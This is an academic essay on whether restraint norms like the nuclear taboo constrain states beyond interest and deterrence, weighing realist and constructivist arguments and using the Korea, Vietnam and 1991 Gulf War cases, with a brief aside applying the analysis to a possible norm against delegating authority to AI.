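# Do restraint norms only track interests and deterrence? The realist objection and a norm against delegating authority to AI

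## What is a restraint norm, and what do realists deny about it?

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. This seems odd because, as the political scientist Nina Tannenwald notes in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), armies rarely leave a weapon alone once they have found it useful, and the world's arsenals held nearly 70,000 nuclear weapons in the 1980s. Nine states still hold about 12,100 warheads, according to *The Rulers of the Nuclear Powers Are Slow Learners* (Wittner 2026). Many informed people expected a different outcome. The economist Thomas Schelling recalled in his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (2005), that in 1960 the novelist C. P. Snow called thermonuclear war within the decade a "mathematical certainty" unless the nuclear powers cut their arsenals drastically, and that nobody thought he was exaggerating.

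Scholars of international relations give two broad explanations for why leaders have held back from using nuclear weapons, according to *Nuclear Shibboleths*, a review of the research by Goddard and Larkin (2025). One is that leaders feared retaliation or saw no military advantage in nuclear use. The other is that they thought it wrong, or feared the judgement of a public that did. In *Five Questions on the Logic of Nuclear Nonuse*, an interview about the review, Larkin and Goddard (2025) link the first explanation to fear and self-preservation and the second to shame and guilt, but add that the two blur together. The same explanations compete whenever a state declines to do something it could do, such as use poison gas or bomb a city. The dispute is over whether the moral rule has any effect of its own.

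### The basic terms

A restraint norm is a shared expectation that an actor ought not to do something it is able to do. An army that could shell a town but holds its fire because soldiers ought not to target civilians is following a norm, whereas one that has run out of shells is not. Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, makes the same point about nuclear weapons, distinguishing the norm, which is a belief about the behaviour, from the behaviour itself. Eighty-one years without a nuclear attack do not, by themselves, prove that a norm exists.

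A taboo, such as the Hindu taboo on eating beef, is a stronger kind of norm. People treat it as absolute, seldom think about it, and expect something awful to happen if anyone breaks it. Tannenwald uses "nuclear taboo" to mean a normative prohibition on using nuclear weapons that people feel is nearly absolute. She admits that the term fits imperfectly, since the nuclear powers own these weapons and openly prepare to use them.

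T. V. Paul, another political scientist, prefers to call non-use a tradition, by which he means a habit of restraint that rests on reputation and precedent and allows exceptions. President Lyndon Johnson appealed to something like this in September 1964, when he said that for "19 peril-filled years" no nation had used atomic weapons against another. Schelling took him to mean that the nuclear states had built up an investment over those years, and that any leader who used the weapons would throw it away.

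Deterrence is restraint caused by fear of a response. Schelling thought the Soviet Union had deterred NATO from intervening in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. Retaliation in kind is a response that uses the same act as the breach, such as a nuclear strike in response to a nuclear strike.

Realism is the view that power and material interest explain what states do, and that norms reflect them. In 1980 the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other, and a realist thinks this explains why neither attacked, without any need for a taboo. Constructivism is the view that shared ideas help to form actors' identities and interests, and also limit their choices. Sweden and Switzerland once assumed that they would acquire nuclear weapons because they saw them as just the latest military technology, but Tannenwald (1999) observes that few people see them that way today.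 A constructivist says that the idea of what a modern army needs had changed. A realist would look for a change in the threat, or for American protection, though Tannenwald points out that neither country had an American guarantee.

### Cost and credibility

Deterrence needs both the prospect of great damage and a credible threat to inflict it, and Goddard and Larkin criticize recent research for conflating the two. Suppose a calculating actor expects to gain G from a breach and puts probability p on a response that would do it damage C. It holds back when p × C is greater than G. If the damage would be a thousand times the gain, any chance of retaliation above one in a thousand is enough to deter it. This illustrates a point Goddard and Larkin take from the political scientist Robert Powell, that the more damaging a war would be, the less credible a threat needs to be.

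Cold War strategists disagreed about whether to rely on the severity of the threatened harm, C, or the probability that the threat would be carried out, p. Kenneth Waltz, a leading realist, thought deterrence depended almost entirely on C, because nobody needs a complicated calculation to see that it is folly to launch an attack that might provoke a nuclear strike on their own country. The Eisenhower administration's policy of "massive retaliation" took the reliance on C to its extreme. Critics of the policy replied that the threat was hard to believe, since in a crisis it would leave the United States to choose between surrender and suicide. Even an enormous C deters little if p is close to zero. Later strategists therefore wanted smaller and more flexible options that an opponent might expect an American president to use.

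Precision weapons show why the distinction matters. The crew of an American bomber can set the B61-12 bomb to yields between 0.3 and 50 kilotons, and its guidance may bring it within five metres of the target. The Minuteman III missile carries 300 kilotons and is much less accurate. Goddard and Larkin cite an estimate that an American strike on China's missile silos would kill three to four million people with Minutemen, and perhaps as few as 700 with precision weapons. If leaders hold back because a nuclear strike would kill so many people, precision weapons make nuclear use more likely. But these weapons also make nuclear threats more believable, so they make nuclear use less likely if credible threats are the reason leaders hold back. The two deterrence explanations therefore make opposite predictions. A strong taboo also predicts continued restraint, so continued restraint would not show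 whether the taboo or a believable threat was responsible.

### What realists deny

Fear of retaliation is the best-known realist explanation for why states do not use nuclear weapons, but realists also give others. A state may hold back because the weapons would be useless against the available targets, or because its stockpile is too small to deplete. It may also worry that using them would encourage other states to do so later, which can restrain it even against an enemy with no nuclear weapons and no nuclear ally. Realists need these other reasons to explain American restraint in the Vietnam War, because North Vietnam could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons.

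Tannenwald, who opposes the realists, describes a stronger and a weaker version of their denial. Some realists would say that no taboo exists. Others would allow that one may exist, but say that nobody can meaningfully separate it from states' material interests or from the plain fact of non-use. The weaker version is harder to answer, because a realist can grant that leaders talk about a taboo, and even that they mean it, while holding that they would have done the same without it. In SGI Quarterly's *The Nuclear Taboo* (2010), an interview, Tannenwald said that even hard-core realists now spoke of a taboo, though they did not accept her whole argument.

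Realists and their critics still disagree about a norm's independent force, meaning the restraint that would disappear if the norm were absent and the material gains and risks stayed the same. Realists put this at or near zero. Tannenwald claims only that the whole pattern of nuclear non-use can't be explained without the taboo, not that the taboo explains most of it. She also doubts that the norm's effect can always be separated from material factors. Antinuclear public opinion, for example, developed together with the taboo. An analyst who treats it as a purely material constraint on a president, and therefore as evidence for realism, is counting part of the norm's effect as material.

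### Five readings of a norm

Much of the argument goes wrong because people mean different things when they say that a norm "held". They could mean at least five things, which differ in how much of the restraint they attribute to the norm.

On the weakest view, states refrain because it suits them, and "norm" is only a label that observers give the pattern. Tannenwald expects traditional realists to see the nuclear taboo as prudence of this sort, and any tradition of non-use as a reflection of what the nuclear powers want. A realist can accept this view, but it does not easily explain why John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, said in October 1953 that the government must somehow "remove the taboo" from nuclear weapons. If the taboo were only a label, he would have had no reason to want it removed. A realist could reply that Dulles may have been worried only about angering allies,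 but even then the norm counted against using the weapons.

Schelling thought the norm against using nuclear weapons works as a focal point, an option on which people converge without an agreement because it stands out from the alternatives. He called it "simply an established convention that nuclear weapons are different". Destructive power alone does not explain this convention, because by the end of the Eisenhower administration American engineers could make nuclear weapons with a smaller yield than the largest conventional bombs, and using even a small one was still unacceptable. The line is drawn at nuclear weapons because everyone can recognize it there. Once a war has crossed that line, there is no natural stopping place between a small bomb and a slightly larger one.

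Schelling found the same thing in the Korean War. American aircraft did not bomb air bases in China, and Chinese aircraft from Manchuria touched their wheels down on North Korean airstrips on the way to their targets to keep to an unwritten rule. He saw another tacit bargain in Europe. Throughout the 1960s Soviet officials denied that a war there could stay non-nuclear, yet the Soviet Union spent heavily on aircraft that could deliver conventional bombs, a capability that would have been useless in a war certain to go nuclear.

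Realists can accept focal points too, since each side keeps to the line because it prefers limited war to unlimited war. But this concedes a little, because interests explain why states want a line without explaining why they settled on this one. Tannenwald presses this point, arguing that people had to create the line between nuclear and conventional weapons and then defend it as the weapons got smaller. Schelling only partly supports the realist side. He gave the taboo much of the credit for the non-use of nuclear weapons, and he thought the feeling behind it was somewhat beyond analysis.

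In *Taboo or tradition?*, Paul (2010) argues that the norm works through reputation. The account begins with a material fact, the horrendous effects of a nuclear attack. Because of these effects, a state that uses nuclear weapons will damage its reputation. Leaders foresee this damage and deter themselves, and repeated restraint becomes a tradition. The tradition restrains them only partly, and they can abandon it if circumstances are pressing enough. A realist can accept this account as well, because it adds a term to C in the notation above.

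But using nuclear weapons hurts a state's reputation only if others object, and if they object because they think it is wrong, the realist's explanation still relies on the norm. A realist could reply that this outrage may be as self-interested as anything else in politics. As Tannenwald herself says, the norm is the only protection that small states without nuclear weapons have against a nuclear attack. Goddard and Larkin leave open whether a tradition belongs with the rationalist explanations. That seems right, because the answer depends at least as much on the audience's motives as on those of the state that holds back.

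Realists reject Tannenwald's idea of an internalised limit. She separates two ways in which a taboo can enter a decision. A leader may weigh other people's disapproval against the gains, which is close to Paul's account. Or a leader may think that the act is simply wrong, that "we just don't do things like this", and then the balance of gains and risks no longer settles the matter. Restraint of the second kind would hold even when a leader stood to gain by breaking the taboo, which is what realists deny. Paul objects that a real taboo forbids people even to discuss breaking it, whereas nuclear states plan for nuclear use and have considered it in several crises. Specialists disagree about how strict the test should be. Harald Müller holds that a taboo allows no exceptions, while Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery compare it to the taboo on killing, which most people hold and still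 set aside in self-defence. The looser standard is more useful here, because a limit can have exceptions and still have force of its own, provided that the people who hold it sometimes give up a real gain for its sake.

Constructivists go furthest and treat the norm as a source of interests and identity. They call this a constitutive effect, meaning that the norm shapes what actors are and want, not just how they pursue it. In Tannenwald's account, the taboo helped to create the category of "weapons of mass destruction" and became part of what it means to be a "civilized" state. Leaders who see their country as civilized in this sense may never be tempted to use nuclear weapons. If this is correct, it damages realism more than the internalised limit does. Deterrence theorists take interests as given and explain restraint by "unacceptable" costs, but they have no account of what makes a cost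 unacceptable. If the norm helped to set that threshold, it partly shaped the interests that were meant to explain it, which a realist cannot accept.

Norms of this kind need not always favour restraint. Tannenwald suggests that the stigma on nuclear weapons may have shielded other weapons from criticism. Larkin and Goddard point out that norms also compete, so someone could defend a small, precise nuclear strike on moral grounds, because it would kill fewer people than a conventional campaign.

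One norm can work in several of these ways at once, and differently for different officials in the same meeting, but the ways fall into two groups. A realist can treat a norm as a label, a focal point or a risk to reputation, because in each case the actor will still break the norm if the gain is large enough. A gain is less likely to outweigh a norm that the actor has internalised as a limit or holds as part of an identity.

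For nuclear weapons the difference can seem academic, because breaking the norm so seldom brings a gain. Matthew Bunn (2026), in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, says that leaders might use these weapons if they believed that they or their country would be better off afterwards, but that deterrence makes a rational decision of that kind hard to imagine. A norm against delegating authority to AI systems, which means giving them effective power over decisions that people no longer make or can no longer reverse, might have no such support. Its breach payoff, which is what an actor gains by breaking the norm while others keep it, could be large, and the obvious way to retaliate in kind would be to delegate more. On the readings that realists accept, the norm would last until some government or company judged that the gain outweighed the consequences. To expect more of it, one would have to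 find a way to make those consequences worse, or show that norms sometimes bind people who stand to gain from breaking them.

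## What is the realist argument, and what evidence could count against it?

Realists seldom set out their case against norms step by step. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. States do whatever they expect to serve their material interests best, above all their survival and power.
2. No authority stands above states to punish one that breaks a norm. Other states will punish it only if they have a material interest in doing so.
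3. A norm changes neither what a state would gain from a breach nor what other states have a material interest in doing about it.
4. Therefore a state that faces the same material gains and risks will act in the same way whether or not the norm exists.

If governments would cut off trade with a state that used poison gas, and would do so because they think gas is wrong, the second premise is false. The norm then gives even a ruler who cares only about power another reason not to use gas. An official who refuses to gas a town because the act disgusts him is a counterexample to the first premise. A realist has to show that such cases are rare or unimportant.

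### Origins, survival and effect

People in this debate often confuse three claims: that states created the norm because it served their interests (origins), that the norm lasts only while it serves those interests (survival), and that the norm has no force of its own, so states would behave the same way without it (effect). The argument above is only for the claim about effect, but it is tempting to support that claim with evidence about origins.

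Suppose a shop owner forbids her staff to take money from the till, purely because theft costs her money. One of her cashiers comes to believe that stealing is wrong. Years later the security cameras break, and he still leaves the money alone, even though he would gain by stealing and nobody would catch him. The owner's interest fully explains where the rule came from, but it doesn't explain the cashier's behavior. In this case the claim about origins is true even though the claim about effect is false.

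The claim about survival may be true or false. If the next owner doesn't care about theft and never mentions the rule to new staff, the rule may disappear when the cashier retires. It would still have kept money in the till until then. A norm can depend on interests in the long run and still change particular decisions.

Tannenwald also separates the origins of a norm from its effects. She argues that the nuclear taboo did not originate in the interests of the nuclear powers. Antinuclear movements, the United Nations and states without nuclear weapons pushed for it, while the United States resisted and consistently voted against UN resolutions that called nuclear use illegal. She says the strategic stalemate between the superpowers also helped, but only from the 1960s, when a tentative taboo had already begun to emerge. If she is right, norms do not always come from powerful states. But this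 does not show that the taboo stopped anybody from using a nuclear weapon, because a norm that idealists created may still have no effect on what states do.

### The argument in realists' own work

In *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994), John Mearsheimer attacks the hope that bodies such as NATO and the European Community would keep the peace after the Cold War. He starts from five assumptions: no authority stands above states, every state has some power to hurt others, no state can be certain what the others intend, states want above all to survive, and they think strategically about how to do so. None of these alone makes states aggressive, but he argues that together they give states reason to fear each other, rely on themselves and seek more power than their rivals have. States therefore care about relative gains, meaning how well they do compared with others, so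 a deal that enriches both sides can fail because it enriches one of them more.

Mearsheimer defines institutions as rules for how states should cooperate and compete. He argues that the most powerful states write these rules to keep or increase their share of power, so institutions mirror the distribution of power and have "no independent effect on state behavior". He grants that NATO helped prevent a third world war, but says that the balance between the two superpowers kept Europe stable, and that NATO was essentially the tool the United States used to manage its side of that balance.

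He does not maintain this position throughout, since he also says that institutions matter on the margins and have "minimal influence", which is still some influence. He also asks whether institutions cause peace, which is a demanding test for a norm, because a norm could fail to prevent wars and still keep armies from using poison gas in them.

John Ruggie, one of the scholars Mearsheimer criticized, replied that nobody doubts the United States pursued its interests after 1945, but that its policymakers also had institutional aims, evident in their stance on the United Nations, NATO and European unification. He added that realists of the time consistently opposed those aims. That opposition is a problem for Mearsheimer, because if these institutions simply expressed American interests, realists should have been the first to see it. He could answer that those realists misjudged American interests,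 but then it becomes hard to know in advance what realism predicts.

Stephen Krasner's *Sovereignty* (1999), which Tannenwald cites as a realist treatment of norms, starts from the observation that states have long professed that they should not interfere in each other's domestic affairs, but strong states have interfered anyway. In 1878, for example, the great powers made new Balkan states promise religious equality as a condition of recognition. Krasner calls this "organized hypocrisy", meaning that a norm is long-lasting even though rulers often violate it. He distinguishes a logic of consequences, in which people do what they expect to turn out best, from a logic of appropriateness, in which they do what someone in their position ought to do. He thinks both affect politics, but that the logic of consequences usually prevails among states because norms conflict, power is unequal and nobody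 has the authority to settle disputes.

These two realists disagree about how long norms last. Mearsheimer expects institutions to change when the distribution of power does, whereas Krasner describes a norm that people keep professing for centuries while they break it. If Krasner is right, leaders still affirming a norm is very poor evidence that it restrains them.

Scott Sagan wrote *Realist Perspectives on Ethical Norms and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) for an anthology that Hirschbein reviews in *Ethics and Weapons of Mass Destruction*. Hirschbein quotes Sagan's quip that most realists could answer a question about the role of ethics in leaders' decisions with "a one-word telegram", namely "None". On Hirschbein's reading, Sagan emphasizes prudence instead, because a belligerent state may provoke its enemies to respond in kind. Hirschbein objects that realists are not really amoral,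 since they tell leaders that they ought to put the survival of the state first. The objection is fair but makes little difference here, because a leader who accepts this duty will act as self-interest recommends, holding back when using a weapon would endanger the state and using it when the state's survival depends on it.

### Four reasons to keep a rule

The law professors Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner, in *A Theory of Customary International Law*, turned this general suspicion into a method. Customary international law consists of rules that states are supposed to follow out of a sense of legal obligation, without having signed a treaty. Goldsmith and Posner doubt that the sense of obligation explains anything, and offer four other reasons why states might keep such rules. One area they studied was prize law, which covers the capture of ships in wartime. Suppose, then, that two countries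 at war leave each other's fishing boats alone. They might do so for any of these reasons:

- Coincidence of interest: each navy has better things to do than chase fishing boats, and would leave them alone whatever the other navy did.
- Coordination: both navies want to avoid attacking fishing boats by mistake, so they need a common signal, such as a flag. Neither cares which flag it is, and neither gains by ignoring it.
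- Cooperation: each navy would gain by seizing the other's boats, but holds back because the other would then seize its own.
- Coercion: one navy is much stronger, and threatens to punish the weaker one if it touches a boat.

Goldsmith and Posner looked at neutrality, diplomatic immunity and maritime jurisdiction as well as prize law. They concluded that most of the supposed rules reflected pure coincidence of interest. They attributed the rest to coercion or to repeated dealings between pairs of states, in which each side holds back so that the other will.

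Those repeated dealings deserve a closer look, because each side would gain from a breach if the other did not respond. Suppose each navy gets 3 points a season when both hold back, 1 point when both seize boats, and 5 points when it seizes boats and the other does not. A navy that starts seizing boats gains 2 points in the first season and loses 2 in every later season, once the other side retaliates. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a navy gives to next season relative to this one. Restraint pays if

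3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ ½. If the first raid is worth 9 points instead of 5, δ has to be at least ¾. A larger breach payoff means that the navy must care more about the future if it is to hold back. And if the first raid leaves the victim permanently unable to retaliate, no value of δ is high enough.

A realist can accept all of this, since nobody in the example needs to think that seizing fishing boats is wrong. But Goldsmith and Posner's method has a weakness, because a state may have an interest in keeping a rule partly because the rule exists. The two navies need a shared idea of what counts as a fishing boat and what counts as a breach, or each will treat the other's retaliation as a fresh attack. Neutral states might also punish only those raids that break a recognized rule. In both cases the rule affects what the navies do by changing what is in their interest,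 and an analyst who asks only whether restraint was in their interest will miss that effect.

### Why a good compliance record proves little

One might answer the realists that states keep most of their treaties. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom largely accept this but reject what other scholars, mostly political scientists and international lawyers, inferred from it. Those scholars had found that compliance was generally good even though states paid little attention to enforcement. They concluded that governments should manage the remaining problems rather than punish offenders, and that future cooperation depended on doing so.

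Downs and colleagues reply that this inference has selection and endogeneity problems. States choose which treaties to join, so those that sign are likely to find compliance easy. States also set the treaties' terms, and often commit to little more than they would have done anyway.

Suppose 100 countries agree to limit a pollutant to 10 tonnes each, and 95 of them already emit less than that. Compliance could be 95 per cent even if the treaty prevented no pollution. Under a limit of 5 tonnes, perhaps only 60 countries would comply, but if most of them had to cut their emissions to do so, the stricter treaty would have changed much more. The important measure is the agreement's depth, meaning how far it moves states from what they would have done without it.

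Deeper agreements also need stronger enforcement. A country that has closed factories to meet the limit would gain more by cheating than a country that has changed nothing, so deterring it takes a larger punishment. This is like raising the value of the first raid in the fishing example from 5 points to 9.

This supports the realists less than it may seem to. A state has no temptation to break a shallow treaty, so its compliance doesn't show whether norms restrain it. Any statistical study of treaty compliance has to account for this.

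### When behaviour can separate norms from interests

Unwritten norms present the same difficulty. Starting under President Kennedy, the United States developed conventional alternatives to nuclear weapons, and it later cut its nuclear arsenal. Tannenwald concedes that both sides can explain this. A realist would point to the stalemate with the Soviet Union, which made nuclear weapons less useful, while Tannenwald would point to the growing stigma attached to them.

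To see where the two sides disagree, we can sort cases by whether a norm exists and whether the material gains from a breach would exceed the material risks. These risks include retaliation but exclude any disapproval that exists only because of the norm.

| | Norm present | Norm absent |
|---|---|---|
| Breach does not pay | Both sides expect restraint, so restraint supports neither. | Both sides expect restraint, which shows only that interest can be enough. |
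| Breach pays | Realists expect a breach. Their critics expect restraint at least some of the time. | Both sides expect a breach. This is the baseline for comparison. |

We can distinguish the two views only in cases where a norm exists and breaking it would benefit the state, but we need to compare those cases with a baseline in which there was no norm. In 1945 American leaders wanted to end the war quickly, Japan could not retaliate in kind, and atomic weapons carried no special stigma. Tannenwald describes the decision to use the bomb as almost a non-decision, in which the few officials with doubts had to justify holding back. Realists and constructivists would both expect this, so it favours neither view, but it does show what leaders did with a weapon they expected to be useful when there was no taboo against using it.

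Suppose 100 governments would each gain from breaching a norm. Ten would hold back even without the norm, perhaps out of caution or confusion, and 40 would hold back with it. The norm's independent effect is the restraint of the additional 30. A single breach does not show that the norm has no effect, because a large enough gain can outweigh it.

Real cases are hard to place in the table because an analyst who sees a state hold back can always conclude that a breach would not have benefited the state, and so move the case to the row where restraint is expected. To avoid this circular reasoning, she has to estimate the net benefit of a breach from what people believed at the time, before she looks at what they did. A staff paper that recommended the attack would help, as would an experiment in which the researcher sets the size of the gain.

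An analyst can also give the norm too little credit. Tannenwald's warning about antinuclear public opinion also applies to an army's lack of readiness. If an army has no crews trained for a nuclear strike because earlier leaders considered one unacceptable, an analyst might record only the lack of crews and conclude that a breach would not have been advantageous. The table therefore cannot capture constitutive effects like this one.

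Tannenwald tests for a nuclear taboo in four American wars against enemies that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. She reasons that a taboo isn't needed to explain restraint if mutual destruction already explains it. Choosing these wars removes the biggest material reason for restraint, but not others, such as a lack of worthwhile targets. Where one of those applies, restraint is still not evidence of a taboo.

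She therefore also examines how officials reasoned. If only material interests mattered, the records should contain arguments about escalation, military usefulness, the supply of bombs and the cost of alternatives. If a taboo mattered too, they should also contain what she calls "taboo talk", in which officials treat the taboo either as a drawback to weigh or as a limit on what they can do. She also asks which side in an argument had to justify itself.

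Realists can object that officials may talk about a taboo without feeling bound by it. Tannenwald answers that some of the officials who talked this way, including Dulles, resented the taboo and had little reason to invent an obstacle to their own plans. This seems to be good evidence that they felt constrained, but weaker evidence that the taboo determined what they did.

Her other argument is less convincing. She says the taboo explanation is more powerful partly because it allows for material interests, whereas the realist explanation excludes norms. But an explanation with more causes will usually fit more of the evidence. A decision that we would have predicted wrongly from material interests alone would be better evidence.

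### Does a violation refute a norm?

Friedrich Kratochwil and John Ruggie argued in 1986 that breaking a norm does not refute it the way an unexpected result can refute a prediction, because a norm is a claim about what people ought to do. Drunk driving does not prove that there is no law against it. To find out whether a norm still holds, Kratochwil and Ruggie would look at how the violator justifies the act and whether others accept the justification. A government that denies a gas attack, or claims that the enemy used gas first, concedes that gas attacks need an excuse.

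A realist can reply that a claim explains nothing if no behaviour could refute it, and that the constructivist makes such a claim if both compliance and a violation followed by an excuse count as confirming the norm. Krasner's hypocrites profess the norm, break it and then make excuses, and they may give up nothing by making them.

Kratochwil and Ruggie's point defends only the claim that a norm exists, which the realist's reply does not dispute. Everyone may agree that a breach calls for an excuse even if the norm restrains nobody. But anyone who claims that the norm does restrain people has to say what evidence would count against that claim. If states that stand to gain from a forbidden act commit it as often as they would have without the norm, and give up nothing to hide or limit the breach, then the norm has no independent force, however sincerely they apologize. A government that chooses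 a less effective weapon so that it can keep its excuse does give something up, but a realist would ask whether it did so only to avoid angering an ally.

Realists should have to meet the same standard. In 1994 Mearsheimer wrote that, with the Soviet Union gone, realists expected NATO either to disappear or to reconstitute itself around the new distribution of power. NATO has since grown from 16 members to 32, and a realist could call that reconstitution. Hardly anything could have contradicted the prediction except NATO staying as it was. The telegram in Sagan's quip is easier to refute. One well-documented case would be enough to refute "None" if the leaders involved believed that a breach would benefit them, expected no punishment for it, and refused because they thought it was wrong. Such a case would not refute "very little", but a realist who falls back on that answer should say how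 many such cases would refute it.

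## Why have nuclear weapons not been used since 1945?

The American wars Tannenwald studied are the obvious place to look for a case that would refute "None". She weighs the taboo against five other explanations: fear of retaliation, fear of setting a precedent, the weapons' lack of military usefulness, material limits such as a shortage of bombs, and a decline in major war. The last can't explain restraint within wars that did take place, which leaves four other explanations.

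Fear of retaliation is probably enough to explain the superpowers' restraint towards each other from the late 1950s, but it explains less about earlier years and about wars against opponents without nuclear weapons. For roughly the first ten years of the nuclear age, the United States had a monopoly or an overwhelming lead. Britain used no nuclear weapon in the Falklands in 1982, and the Soviet Union accepted defeat in Afghanistan without using one, though neither Argentina nor the Afghan resistance could have retaliated in kind.

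Non-nuclear states have also attacked nuclear-armed ones, or their troops, as China did in Korea, Argentina in the Falklands and Iraq in 1991. Paul's *Nuclear Taboo and War Initiation in Regional Conflicts* examines how such states weighed the decision to go to war. Tannenwald suggests they may have counted on the taboo. Argentina's generals may equally have reasoned that islands with about 1,800 inhabitants mattered too little for any British government to use an atomic bomb.

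### Korea, 1950–53

China entered the Korean War in force at the end of November 1950 and threatened the American-led army with disaster. China had no nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union, which had tested its first in 1949, had little ability to strike the United States. American officials feared Soviet intervention but thought Moscow would not risk a world war while it was so much weaker. President Truman and his advisers discussed atomic weapons on and off during the first year of the war, but privately ruled them out.

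The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the president's senior military advisers, had military reasons not to use nuclear weapons in Korea. They saw few useful targets there, and they wanted to keep the small stockpile for Europe. They also feared that if the bomb failed to decide the battle, it would be a weaker deterrent elsewhere. In March 1951 a Johns Hopkins University research group working with the Far East Command reported that there were in fact many large targets, but it also found that almost no American or allied troops had any training for a nuclear battlefield. Only B-29 bombers from Japan or Okinawa could have delivered the weapons, and an exercise that autumn confirmed how hard it was to find massed enemy troops in time.

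Tannenwald argues that these military judgements don't fully explain Truman's restraint, because they depended partly on the stigma. Officers who wanted to use the bomb tended to find good targets, while those who opposed it tended to find none. She also traces the lack of training to Truman's reluctance, after Hiroshima, to treat the bomb as an ordinary weapon. Her point about training is stronger, since the officers who opposed using the bomb may have done so because they saw no good targets.

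In the records, American officials often worried about what others would think. A State Department officer warned in November 1950 that the world would react very differently to atomic bombs even if they did only what conventional bombs could do, because it saw the weapon as "a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning". Three weeks later Truman told reporters that the bomb was under active consideration and that commanders in the field would decide whether to use it. Pauly (2010) points out in *Containing the Atom* that this was untrue, but the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington to plead against using the bomb. American diplomats reported complaints that the United States would do to Asians what it would not do to Europeans. Even the Joint Chiefs began to list world opinion among their reasons for restraint.

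Some officials had moral objections of their own. Dean Rusk, then assistant secretary of state for the Far East, later said that Americans would have worn the mark of Cain for generations if they had destroyed Chinese cities. Truman recalled that he could not bring himself to order the slaughter of 25 million people, but he added that he could not order a third world war either, so it is hard to separate his conscience from his fear of escalation.

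The most telling episode concerned a dam on the Yalu River. Hoyt Vandenberg, the air force chief of staff, had the largest conventional bomb in the American arsenal dropped on it. The bomb left a small scar, and Vandenberg reported that only a nuclear weapon would destroy the dam. Truman refused to use one, although this was at least one target that conventional bombs could not destroy, though destroying it would hardly have won the war. Yet in April 1951 General Matthew Ridgway, the new commander in Korea, received authority for an atomic strike if China launched a major air attack from outside the country, which his superiors would not have given him if they had found nuclear use unthinkable.

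Under President Eisenhower, the material obstacles to using the bomb shrank and the wish to use it grew. The stockpile had risen from 250 weapons in 1949 to 1,187 in 1953, and now included tactical ones. The National Security Council, where the president met his senior advisers, discussed using nuclear weapons seven times in the spring of 1953. Eisenhower thought atomic weapons were cheaper than conventional ones and suggested the Kaesong area as a target. He and Dulles agreed in March that they would somehow have to destroy the "tabu", and Dulles conceded that they could not use the bomb given the state of world opinion at the time. Soviet retaliation seems to have worried them much less. Eisenhower was speaking privately to his advisers, so he was not bluffing to an enemy.

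In May the council nevertheless approved a contingency plan for the following year. If the peace talks broke down, American forces would use mustard gas to drive Chinese soldiers out of their trenches and then attack them with atomic weapons. A few weeks later China agreed to acceptable terms, so nobody had to decide whether to carry out the plan. Tannenwald says the taboo gave other things time to happen. That seems about right, but it leaves open whether the taboo would have held in 1954.

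### Vietnam

Vietnam is a harder test for realists, because the United States lost without using its nuclear weapons. It had plenty of warheads, and low-yield weapons could have hit ports, bridges, railways and airfields. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, later thought that such strikes might have killed fewer people than the war did. North Vietnam had no nuclear weapons, and Bundy recalled that fear of Soviet or Chinese nuclear retaliation had very little to do with American restraint.

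Officials did worry that a nuclear strike on North Vietnam might bring in China, as the advance through North Korea had done. They also feared that a war with China might force the United States to use more nuclear weapons and, at worst, draw in the Soviet Union. The Joint Chiefs rated these risks much lower than the civilians did. In March 1964 they told the secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, that nuclear attacks had a far better chance than conventional ones of stopping a Chinese army.

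In *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia* (1967), written for the Pentagon, the physicists Freeman Dyson and Steven Weinberg and two other scientists concluded that nuclear weapons would not be decisive against small groups of men moving through forest. American bases would be much better targets if the Soviet Union or China gave the other side nuclear weapons to retaliate with. This reasoning was military and political, so the study strongly supports the realist objection.

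The best evidence for the taboo is how reluctant top officials were to even consider using nuclear weapons in Vietnam. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, said he had privately advised both Kennedy and Johnson never to use them first, contrary to official policy. A White House memo of September 1967 listed seven ways to speed up the war and called the nuclear option "virtually unthinkable". In early 1968 the American commander, William Westmoreland, set up a secret group to study nuclear options for relieving the marines under siege at Khe Sanh. The administration shut it down because it feared the press would find out, which suggests that it feared publicity at least as much as using the weapons.

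In 1965 Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the military, ran something like an experiment on this point. He described to State Department planners hypothetical weapons in which a nuclear explosion would propel metal projectiles or a load of conventional munitions, so that only conventional effects would reach the target. In one version the explosion would take place inside the United States. The planners still opposed every version. Cohen concluded that they cared only that someone had detonated a nuclear device in anger, not what kind of explosive it was or where it went off.

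Cohen's story is hard to explain by concern about civilian deaths or fallout in Vietnam. Fear of the reaction abroad would fit better, since by his own account the planners objected on political grounds. He had also promoted these weapons without success, which gave him some reason to portray his audience as irrational.

President Nixon had few such scruples. In 1969 Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, and a few associates drew up Operation Duck Hook, a plan for a massive attack on North Vietnam that may have included nuclear strikes on the passes of the Ho Chi Minh Trail. Nixon cancelled it after the huge anti-war protests that October, and his memoirs suggest that the protests undermined it. Tannenwald thinks he would have used tactical nuclear weapons if he could have done so in secret. On this reading, the taboo restrained Nixon only because other people would have objected.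 Even this may overstate the taboo's role, because the marchers were protesting against the war and knew nothing of the nuclear options. They might have stopped a purely conventional Duck Hook just as well.

### The 1991 Gulf War

When Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, it had the world's fourth-largest army but no nuclear weapons. American and allied ships in the Persian Gulf carried nearly a thousand nuclear weapons. The Cold War was ending, so a Soviet response was much less of a worry. The desert also suited small nuclear weapons, which could have hit massed troops and buried bunkers with few civilians nearby. Some press reports suggested that in certain circumstances using them would kill fewer people on both sides than a conventional campaign.

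Military planners examined nuclear replies to an Iraqi chemical or biological attack. Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Defense Secretary Dick Cheney that they should not even think about it. But Powell's memoir, *My American Journey* (1995), also reports the planners' finding that it would take a considerable number of small weapons to do serious damage to a single armoured division spread out across the desert. The options never reached the political level. In December 1990 President George H. W. Bush decided that the United States would not use nuclear or chemical weapons, even in response to a chemical attack. He did not tell the Iraqis, and in January his officials hinted at the opposite.

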